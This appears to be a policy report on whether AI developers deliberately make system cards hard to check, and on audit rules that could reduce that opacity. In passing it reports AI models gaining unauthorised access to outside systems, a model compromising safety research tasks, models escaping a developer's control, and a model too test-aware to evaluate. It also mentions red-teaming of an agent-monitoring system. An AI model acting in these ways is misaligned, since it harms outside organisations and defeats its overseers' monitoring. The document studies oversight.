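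METR discloses much of this itself. It works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free use of the company's models.

Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment, and METR could only report this. His suggestion that the arrangement also looks like an attempt to evade oversight is harder to accept, because METR had by then published a finding that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, and two months later it published another finding that the company is unlikely to have wanted.

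### Why some checks never happened

METR's published accounts don't describe it giving up because the next check looked too slow to be worth its staff's time. An unpaid auditor would be expected to do so at some point, and METR charges Anthropic nothing. METR kept asking questions in the pilot review and in March, and it spent about 1,100 hours on the assessment in the autumn. It can fund such work, having announced commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. An independent journalist or academic would give up much sooner.

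Some checks went undone for other reasons. The October review was light because METR had agreed to limited access, and the check on computing power ended because Anthropic withdrew it.

Another case from the pilot review comes closer to the stopping rule. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own dataset of model misbehaviour. After talking to Anthropic's researchers, it decided against the test because it expected to learn little, not because the test would take long. The dataset didn't match the behaviours that the monitors were meant to detect. That was probably the right decision, but it shows that a developer could discourage a check by persuading the reviewer that it isn't worth doing. This may be easier than making the check slow, though an honest developer would often give the same advice.

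In all of these reviews, Anthropic largely controlled how hard it was to get another question answered, because it decided whom METR could talk to, which requests to grant and how much its staff would look up. In the signal-jamming model, however, the delay has to be hidden, and the limits on METR's work were mostly disclosed. Anthropic redacted passages openly, and METR published the terms of each review and reported the check that Anthropic had dropped. The redactions affected the public, which could not have obtained the missing evidence however much time it spent.

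Hidden padding would be much harder to detect. METR didn't publish how long Anthropic took to answer each question or how long the answers should have taken, so readers can't rule out that some answers took longer than necessary. Giving reviewers access like an employee's would reduce this problem, because they could search the company's files instead of waiting for someone to reply.

The company's own files can be hard to search, too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic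 then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide the fourth incident, since it had already published three like it. It overlooked the incident because the search was difficult, which makes this a good example of intrinsic cost. METR's request also led Anthropic to discover the mistake before METR had read anything. Similarly, Anthropic corrected its answer to the question about the chain of thought once it had to produce details. Neither the shopping model nor the model of weakened audits includes this benefit of outside review, because in both the firm already knows how much it has obfuscated and the inspection can only inform someone else.

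Reviewers can also answer some questions without relying on what the developer tells them. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A working attack is evidence that a system has a weakness, whether or not the developer has been candid, but it doesn't help show that no serious weakness remains.

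### Developers that volunteer

METR says it has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All of the reviews of risk reports concern Anthropic. On the page for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company described the report as practice for obligations it might later take on. A developer that wanted to exhaust its reviewers would be unlikely to volunteer for practice, because it could avoid them by declining. The absence of obvious stalling at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about developers that have never invited a review.

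Companies can also influence which reviews the public sees, by vetoing publication where they have that right or by not inviting critical reviewers back. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives reviewers some reason to soften their criticism. METR's right to disclose redactions helps when a company controls publication, but not when the review never takes place.

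These biases all tend to make the published cases look better than average, so the unfavourable findings are the most informative. Anthropic chose to be reviewed and knew that METR would read the private version of its August report, yet it still told the public "not yet by a factor of 2" without giving the estimate that put the figure just below 2. A developer that expects no such reviewer has even less reason to include the number.

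## Deliberate obfuscation compared with other causes of opacity

Anthropic could have had several reasons for leaving its estimate of just below 2 out of the public report. The number was worrying, and competitors might have found it useful. A lawyer might have preferred an upper limit to a figure that could turn out wrong, and the staff who made the estimate may not have trusted it enough to publish it. Any of these reasons could have led Anthropic to write "not yet by a factor of 2", so we can't infer the reason from the wording.

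It is also hard to tell why a whole document lacks detail. In 2024, NTIA compared several developers' documents and then complained that it was hard to distinguish obfuscation from unknowns. Google's card for PaLM 2 lacked detail about training data. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or training method in its technical report on the model. BigScience, a research project, described the specific data sources behind its model BLOOMZ. NTIA concluded that such differences "may or may not be justified by the underlying system."

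BLOOMZ shows that a developer can document the data behind a large language model, but it doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI chose not to. BigScience, which developed BLOOMZ, had no product to protect, so commercial secrecy would explain the difference just as well as a wish to avoid scrutiny.

Readers often have to guess at a developer's reasoning. After reading a 120-page document full of statistics and methodology, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist could defend its conclusions only by supposing that the developer "might have had other reasons for thinking so" and hadn't mentioned them (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*).

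### Innocent explanations

**Trade secrecy.** In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls for AI companies to publish enough for others to copy their safety methods. She often talks to researchers at these companies who study competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports for practical ideas, and she explains that companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors in private. A company worried about its lead could decide to publish less, since any account that lets an outsider repeat a result also lets a rival repeat it.

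The redactions give this explanation some support. In its study of four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more from the later assessment of research acceleration, a subject on which a competitor could learn a lot, but METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. A company that mainly wanted to hide bad news would have cared more about redacting the conclusions than the evidence, although METR might not have agreed to that.

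**Security.** Some details, such as the prompts of OpenAI's pandemic experts, would help attackers or people trying to make weapons, but outsiders can't easily check whether that is why a detail was withheld. Anthropic redacted an appendix of its February 2026 risk report, including the title. The next appendix is about protecting model weights (the files that make up a model) from theft, so the reason may well have been security, but readers can't confirm it.

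**Legal caution.** Developers can get into legal trouble both for warning the public and for reassuring it. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relying largely on admissions by the companies and their leaders. The groups quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

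The same month, California sued OpenAI over its reassurances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test experimental models under strict control. A lawyer who read both complaints might advise a developer to avoid both stark warnings and firm promises, which would leave vague statements that are hard to check. However, both suits came after most of the cards discussed here, and there is no public evidence that lawyers made any of those cards vaguer.

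Legal caution can make documents longer. When Anthropic filed to go public, its description of the risks to investors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic's description is more than twice as long as the average system card and would take nearly five hours to read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate but warned that some parts still matter. Readers therefore have to search for those parts, even if the company added the rest only to protect itself from lawsuits.

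The law can also spread information across more documents. Anthropic's February risk report uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while separate compliance documents deal with the definition in California's AI transparency law, SB 53. A reader comparing the company's argument with its legal duties has to read both.

**Haste.** Developers usually publish a system card on the day they release the model, so they have to finish testing and writing by then. The errors in the Fable 5 card look more like the result of haste than of strategy, because the worst of them made the model seem riskier than Anthropic thought it was.

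Some critics accused Anthropic of deliberately hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of its share filing. Mowshowitz replied that the company couldn't have prepared full statements to the required standard within 26 days, that readers could work out the results in other ways, and that he expected them in the next amendment. Investors could test this innocent explanation by waiting for the amendment. Readers of a system card usually can't do the same, because developers rarely face a deadline for supplying what they left out.

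The February section on automated research also looks more like hurried or low-priority work than an attempt to exhaust readers. It is five pages long, compared with 45 for the section on sabotage, and it doesn't support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

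**Immature science.** Sometimes a developer can't make a claim checkable because nobody knows how to check it. Cotra argues that this is true of much of the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. It is hard to put a limit on the risk even for the next few months, because progress could suddenly accelerate.

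She concludes that companies' claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. An auditor can check whether a model refused 98 percent of a set of requests, but can't check in the same way whether the risk of losing control is "very low", because nobody has agreed what evidence would show that it isn't.

Reviewers with private access have had this difficulty too. METR found that much of the redacted evidence about research acceleration had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on Anthropic's evaluations, describes a judgement about a model's autonomy that rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It adds that Apollo Research couldn't get meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested. Readers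 couldn't have solved either problem by spending more time with the card.

*Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting evaluations, points out that a lack of common standards makes opacity worse. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership warned NTIA that without clear standards, organisations might take inconsistent approaches and omit key information.

Neither problem justifies every gap in a system card. A developer knows which version of a model it tested and how many questions it asked, and can publish those facts without new research.

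### The case for strategy

A developer that rates its model's risk as low can release the model sooner and has a better argument against new rules. This gives developers a reason to understate the risk, or to make a weak case for a low rating hard to inspect.

The incentive to obfuscate may well grow, and this may make system cards worse. If models become more dangerous, a developer that still wants to call the risk low will have to stretch its evidence further. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, so frankness could do the company more harm. It might even want to hide the risk from its own employees, for fear that they would object. Meanwhile, more of the relevant evidence would be commercially secret, and reviewers would have less time before the next release. Developers might also have system cards written by AI systems that were only just good enough.

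Other changes could improve the cards. AI can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than people can, and developers may take more care over documents that governments rely on. Several of the expected causes of decline are innocent, so a drop in quality wouldn't by itself show that developers had become more deceptive.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use the language of safety to steer governments away from binding rules. They adapt the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid existing law and efforts to change the law. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects users' messages but also saves a company the cost of answering government requests for them. Safety evaluations can help a company influence future law, because they make voluntary commitments look like an adequate substitute for binding rules.

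Their best evidence is an apparent inconsistency in how companies describe evaluations. When defending its voluntary policy, Anthropic calls evaluations "strong evidence" of a model's abilities. But in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a proposed California law, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI likewise called the science "nascent" and urged governments to help develop it.

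Both descriptions could be sincere. A company can revise its own policy within weeks if a test proves misleading, whereas a legislature takes much longer to correct a law. Yew and Judge don't claim that the evaluations are necessarily ineffective. But immature science is a much better reason for publishing more evidence, as Cotra wants, than for publishing less. If a developer cites the immaturity of the science to argue against regulation while withholding raw results that would help it mature, the argument looks more self-serving.

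*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, comes closest to finding signs of strategy within a card. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's card includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card also shows that the model had become worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads.

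The researchers complain that Anthropic reported these results quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and they regard this as the clearest sign that the card flatters the model. Someone who only skimmed the card would get a better impression of the model than someone who read it all. Still, the evidence of intent is weak. The researchers assessed how the results were presented, not how long each one took to find, and the headline might be a fair summary if the overall risk was low. Anthropic also included the damaging test. Simula describes comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so Anthropic may be following industry conventions.

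No known document, testimony or court record shows that a developer deliberately made a system card hard to check. Several legal cases have produced evidence or allegations about candour at OpenAI, but none of it shows deliberate obfuscation of a system card.

- In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission, three witnesses, including the former safety employee Rosie Campbell, suggested that the company wasn't properly fulfilling that mission, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Mira Murati, a former technology chief, testified that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her complaint concerned what he told colleagues, not what OpenAI published. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) records.
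- In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of "a web of deceit" in marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable. It objects, for example, to advertisements that don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. Advertisements that leave out a warning are misleading for a different reason from a document that is hard to check.
- The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" an investigation into models that escaped its control. According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

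California's allegation is the most relevant because it concerns an investigator who was trying to check something. If a court accepts the allegation, the most likely explanation would be that OpenAI wanted to weaken an audit, since it faces penalties. The court's finding would be much weaker evidence about a voluntary system card.

Better evidence could still emerge. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes a subpoena for the names of employees who raised safety concerns. They might know who asked for changes to a card and why. OpenAI has also said it will share a technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face with the authorities and publish its findings.

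### Differences between companies and voluntary bad news

AI developers' scores on the 2025 transparency index ranged from 14 to 95. If a common incentive made every developer opaque, we might expect their scores to be similar. Stanford HAI concludes that individual companies' priorities explain transparency better than industry-wide incentives do.

The rankings have also changed quickly. Among the six companies that the index scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. The science can't have become much harder for Meta and much easier for AI21 Labs in two years, so these changes are evidence against explaining opacity by technical difficulty, or by an incentive that all companies share equally.

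Companies could still differ in how much they disclose for strategic reasons, because they have different customers and different things to hide. Even in Ellison and Wolitzky's model, firms may choose different amounts of obfuscation. Stanford HAI also found that the whole industry was opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the models' effects on society. A shared incentive could explain this, and commercial secrecy is the obvious candidate for training data and computing power.

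Developers also publish bad news about themselves, which a company trying to hide every weakness would not do. In its August report, for example, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that outsiders had apparently not noticed.

Anthropic's admissions suggest that it doesn't conceal everything that would embarrass it, though it may still conceal some things selectively. The admissions could also be strategic. A company may admit some faults to win trust for its other claims, or because it expects them to come out anyway. METR was going to read the private report, and employees could have talked. Admissions also make a document longer, so a more damaging fact might escape notice. But these explanations are less simple, and they make the theory very hard to refute, since both silence and candour would then count as signs of strategy.

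### How the five predictions fare

**Opacity persists among expert readers.** Researchers at METR and Simula, and those who applied the STREAM standard, all know the subject well, yet they all found important claims they couldn't check. This is only weak evidence of deliberate obfuscation, because trade secrecy and immature science would have the same effect, and because most of the obstacles these experts met were omissions, which the signal-jamming model doesn't cover.

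**Developers offset better tools with more opacity.** Nobody can test whether they do yet, because nobody has measured how long the same checks took before and after AI tools became available. Cards have become very long, but developers also run more tests than they used to. When Anthropic gave METR much more access in the autumn, it also redacted much more from what METR published. This resembles an offset, but the redactions didn't slow METR down, and a developer that wanted to exhaust its auditor would have restricted its access.

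The idea that transparent developers gain from opaque rivals is also untested, since no study has followed customers to see whether a difficult card stops them from comparing models. The lawsuit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund suggests that transparency can hurt developers, because the plaintiffs used the companies' own admissions against them. But they also sued Meta, which had published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, so saying less offered little protection.

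If the prediction is right, developers with clear cards also have little reason to seek common rules. Yet OpenAI has asked California to toughen a safety law, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic's risk reports include recommendations for the whole industry. This is only slight evidence against the prediction, because neither action necessarily involves clearer cards and both companies may have other motives.

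In the signal-jamming model, opacity need not rise steadily with risk. This prediction can't be tested with the available evidence either, because a test would require a measure of each AI model's safety that doesn't depend on the developer's own documents. The prediction is also hard to falsify, since it allows both an uneven pattern and a steady rise.

If the obfuscation is deliberate, padding should appear where checking would otherwise be easy. The evidence for this is mixed. Missing question counts and inconsistent headings fit the prediction, but haste and the lack of standards would produce them in the same places. Anthropic withheld the most about research acceleration, where checking is hard anyway. That would contradict the prediction if the company had done it to discourage checking, but it gave a different reason.

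The predictions have not helped much to identify the cause. None has clearly failed, but the only one with real support also follows from several innocent explanations.

### Studies that could separate the causes

Researchers could begin by comparing good and bad results within a single card. The same company wrote both under the same deadline, so haste and general secrecy should affect them about equally. An independent panel would first classify the results using only the scores, for example by whether the model was safer or less safe than its predecessor. The researchers would then time other readers as they looked up basic facts about each test, such as the model version, the safeguards in place and the number of runs.

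Bad results may need more explanation than good ones, as Bloomfield observed about company losses. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking readers to find only basic facts, such as the model version, which take no more words to state for a bad result than for a good one. They could also follow the same test from one card to the next. Suppose that readers need 10 minutes to check a prompt-injection test on which the model improved, and 16 minutes in the next card, where it got worse. For a test on which the model improved both times, they need 10 minutes and then 11. The new card seems to take about a minute longer in general, so the other 5 minutes would be associated with the bad result. One such difference could be chance, but the same pattern across dozens of tests would be hard to explain without deliberate obfuscation.

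A change in audit rules would provide another test. If auditors stopped accepting claims they couldn't check, developers that had been padding their documents to prevent checks would have a reason to make checking faster. The change would not remove opacity caused by trade secrets or immature science. Researchers would need to measure how long checks take before and after the change, and compare the affected developers with others that faced no new rule. Even then, it would be difficult to distinguish deliberate obfuscation from haste, because a stricter rule also gives a hurried developer a reason to spend more time on its cards.

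METR's new access at Anthropic may offer the best opportunity to measure hidden delay. One member of the team could ask the company for a document and record how long the answer took, while a colleague looked for the same document in the company's files. If the colleague found it in 20 minutes and the company took eight days, the delay would need an explanation other than the difficulty of finding the document. Staff might simply have been busy, so the team would need to repeat this with many questions and compare the waits for reassuring and damaging answers, which a staff shortage should delay about equally. Legal review might take longer for the damaging ones, so METR would also have to ask when the lawyers received each answer and when they released it.

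An experiment could test whether slow checks discourage reviewers from checking further. Researchers would pay people to check one claim in a system card and give a randomly chosen half extra pages of irrelevant detail. Everyone would then estimate how long a second claim would take to check and decide whether to check it for a fixed reward. If the group with the extra pages gave higher estimates and declined the second check more often, that would suggest signal-jamming could work. The researchers could also vary whether the second claim came from the same developer, to see whether reviewers blame the delay on the subject or the developer.

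## Audit rules that reduce the gain from opacity

Lawmakers can write rules that make opacity in system cards less rewarding without knowing whether it is intentional. An auditor stops when she expects the next check to take more work than it is worth. Rules can change what the developer gets when she stops, how much work each check takes, and who pays for the checks and chooses them. The developer with 20 claims can serve as a test case. An unpadded check takes 10 hours, a padded one takes 35, and the auditor does the next check only if she expects it to take less than 30.

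### What happens to unchecked claims

A developer gains from exhausting the auditor only if the claims she didn't get to check still count in its favour. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that the auditor instead draw an *adverse inference* when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This means treating the missing information as evidence against the company that could have supplied it.

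They cite two standards from financial auditing, ISA 705 and AS 3105, as precedents. Both are milder than the phrase "adverse inference" suggests. An accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies her opinion if the gap is limited, and declines to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, but she doesn't call the accounts false. The closest equivalent in an AI audit would be a formal verdict of "could not verify" beside each claim the auditor couldn't check. If she had checked only five of 20 claims, readers would know that, and wouldn't assume she had found nothing wrong with the other 15.

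The verdict matters only if it has consequences. US securities regulators generally reject a public company's accounts when the auditor declines to give an opinion, so managers have a strong reason to supply the evidence the auditor needs. No US state law on frontier AI blocks a model's release when an auditor can't verify a developer's claim.

Adverse inference could also punish developers for withholding information that they should keep secret, such as the prompts of OpenAI's pandemic experts. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers withhold the details of a biology test, eight for safety and two because the test went badly. An auditor who assumed that all ten had bad results would be wrong about eight. Now suppose that the developers can show her the details privately, and that seven of the eight do so while the two with bad results still refuse. If she assumes bad results only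 for the three that refuse, she is right about two of them. Private access therefore answers most of the objection, and Brundage and colleagues would send the remaining disputes to independent arbitration.

A developer could avoid a reported refusal by answering every question slowly. If each answer takes three weeks, the auditor runs out of time with no refusal to report. A deadline would help. For example, a question still unanswered after ten working days would count as a refusal unless the developer could explain the delay. The auditor would need some discretion, because some honest answers take longer, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows.

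She should also record why she couldn't verify a claim. If nobody knows how to measure a risk, the missing measurement isn't evidence that the developer is hiding anything, though it may still be a good reason not to release the model.

Penalties for misleading statements are a more familiar remedy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models, or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This discourages lying, but it does much less to discourage obfuscation in which every sentence is true. Even Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would be hard to prosecute, because it was consistent with the estimate it left out.

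### The rules in Europe, California, New York and Illinois

Four sets of rules now cover the documents of large developers, but only one of them will require a yearly audit.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it has allowed fines since August 2026 | External evaluation, if the developer can find qualified evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
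| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing and following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories report on their models' risks to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that many developers had signed the Code, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. They also pointed out that the duty to arrange an external evaluation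 depends on finding a qualified evaluator, which could be hard while there are so few. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny might therefore make little effort to find one.

California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York amended its law in March 2026 to follow California's closely. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

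In New York, such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

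These rules make redactions visible but do little about search costs. A developer can meet the duty by including the summaries in a system card of any length. Because the law requires only summaries of the assessments, a developer can also leave out the model version, the elicitation details or the number of runs without making a redaction it would have to justify. New York's new AI office could ask for more detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking powers of the department that houses the office as broad.

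The office is new and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November, when the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, the office had opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the fees it owes (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026).

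The fines for more serious violations are also small for companies of this size. New York's amendments cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the smallest company covered takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If a misleading statement had a 10 percent chance of drawing the full first fine, the expected cost would be less than two hours of that company's revenue. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover and would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

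Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

The engrossed, pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors everything they reasonably need, including the unredacted originals of published documents. The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe the information she reviewed. But the bill doesn't specify what she should conclude about a claim she couldn't check. If auditors treat such claims as compliant, a developer will still gain by slowing them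 down. The state could easily fix this by requiring each report to list unverified claims.

Illinois audits also test developers against their own frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer that promises little is easy to approve. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims were often too vague to verify, and they want auditors to judge companies by regulations and the industry's best practices as well. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers give an example, in advance, of evidence they would find worrying. A narrower fix would be to require that example in every framework and make developers explain any later change of mind.

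Tougher audits could encourage developers to publish nothing, since critics can attack only what they can read. A legal minimum reduces this danger by making it illegal for large developers to publish nothing. But a developer that reveals more than the minimum, as Anthropic did with its 133 million contractor chats, is still exposed to criticism. New York partly solves this problem by having large developers confidentially send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so developers can tell officials something alarming without attracting press coverage, but outside experts can't check what they report.

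*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing these reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials could then spot a weak argument without each state having to request the same evidence.

The yearly audit in Illinois also reduces the danger of regulatory opportunism, because every large developer gets one, however easy it is to inspect.

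### The cost of checking

**Templates and audit cards.** A reporting template saves readers time looking for basic facts. STREAM does this for biology and chemistry tests. An audit card records who carried out an evaluation, what they tested and how, what access they had, who selected and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. The auditors also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations for each choice.

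*Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, including developers' own documents and outside evaluations, to see what was missing from them.

| Information | Reports that gave at least some |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18 of 20 |
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| The evaluators' access, computing power or time | 7 of 20 |
| How the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 of 20 |
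| Changes that would make the results out of date | 0 of 20 |

Even the three reports that discussed selection or contracts mostly did so for people hired as a human comparison, not for the evaluators. Practice also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the company could have reported more in its weaker documents.

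These scores measure only how fully a report describes the evaluation. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for that item. But at the time, only two of 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks called for information about the evaluators' access and resources, and none of the six company policies did.

A template could easily become a box-ticking exercise. A developer could fill every elicitation field with "expert elicitation", or overwhelm a careful reader with correct but trivial entries. Templates still help expose some obfuscation, because a blank field is easier to notice than a fact missing from a 319-page card. To discourage uninformative answers, an auditor could pick a few fields at random and ask for the records behind them. Brundage and colleagues, who also worry about box-ticking, would let auditors choose their own methods and widen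 an audit when they find something unexpected.

Filling in templates takes time too, and auditors often have little to spare. One expert interviewed for *Audit Cards* said that time pressure is already a reason evaluation reports leave out information about the evaluators.

**Evaluation cards.** Software can do some of this work without developers having to complete another form. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that collects published results and converts them to a common format. It matches different names for the same model and traces each score to a particular test. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is actually its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a smaller test. A reader who found only the headline score might have compared it with another model's result on different questions.

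The system also flags missing settings and shows whether the developer or someone else reported a score. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models:

- For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

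The second figure is especially important for auditors. If only the developer has published a score, nobody can quickly check it against another result, and the third figure suggests that a second result would often disagree. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, so the disagreements don't show that anyone misreported a score.

Reuel and colleagues compared developers' reports with outside reports on the same models and tests. The outside reports filled in 16.6 percent of the fields for settings, while the developers' reports filled in none. Developers could fix this by adding a few lines per test. But the software can't supply unpublished settings or judge whether testers drew out a model's full ability.

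**Secure access.** Templates don't help if the evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company takeovers, where a small team examines a target's confidential records in a closed room and doesn't share them with colleagues who could exploit them commercially. AI auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices or on computers that the developer monitors. Technical methods for protecting both sides' secrets during an evaluation are less mature. OpenMined, a privacy software project, has tested one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

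Direct access removes the developer's control over some of the delay. Suppose 20 of the 25 hours of padding in the example come from waiting for staff to find documents. An auditor who can search the files herself can finish a check in 15 hours instead of 35, so she continues the audit.

Security rules can bring the delay back. The Illinois bill lets developers ban auditors from taking notes or copying documents, and require them to read everything on site. If these restrictions doubled the time per check to 30 hours, the auditor would again be on the point of giving up. Some restrictions are necessary, since a stolen document could help a competitor or an attacker. The developer and auditor could agree on them before the audit starts and limit the strictest ones to the most sensitive records. An independent mediator could settle complaints quickly, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for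 access disputes in general.

An audit is of little use if the released model differs from the one tested. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-6.2 Astra while SecureBio was still testing it. An auditor can look for differences by comparing statistical patterns in the tested model's answers with those in the public version's answers. The stampr-AI project already checks for changes in such "fingerprints" without the developer's help.

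A match doesn't prove that the whole product is the same, because the developer might have changed a filter, given the model a new tool or sent some users to another model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions change. Hardware that keeps a tamper-evident record of which model is running could provide stronger proof, but they consider the most demanding version of this infeasible today.

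AI systems can search a long card for every mention of a test much faster than a person can, so padding a card is a less effective way to hide information. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI system analyse records that are too sensitive to share and give the auditor only a summary. The auditor would have to control that system or test it thoroughly, because a developer that supplied its own could decide what the summary left out.

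Developers may offset a faster reading tool by taking longer to answer questions, just as retailers found ways around Pricewatch's rules. Tools that developers can't delay, such as direct access to files or a fingerprint test on the public model, are much harder to offset. Easier checking also works better with a "could not verify" verdict. If unchecked claims no longer help a developer, it has little reason to use up the time a new tool saves by adding delays.

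### Who pays and who chooses what to check

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. Costs rise quickly when an auditor stops accepting the company's claims without checking them, though the cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
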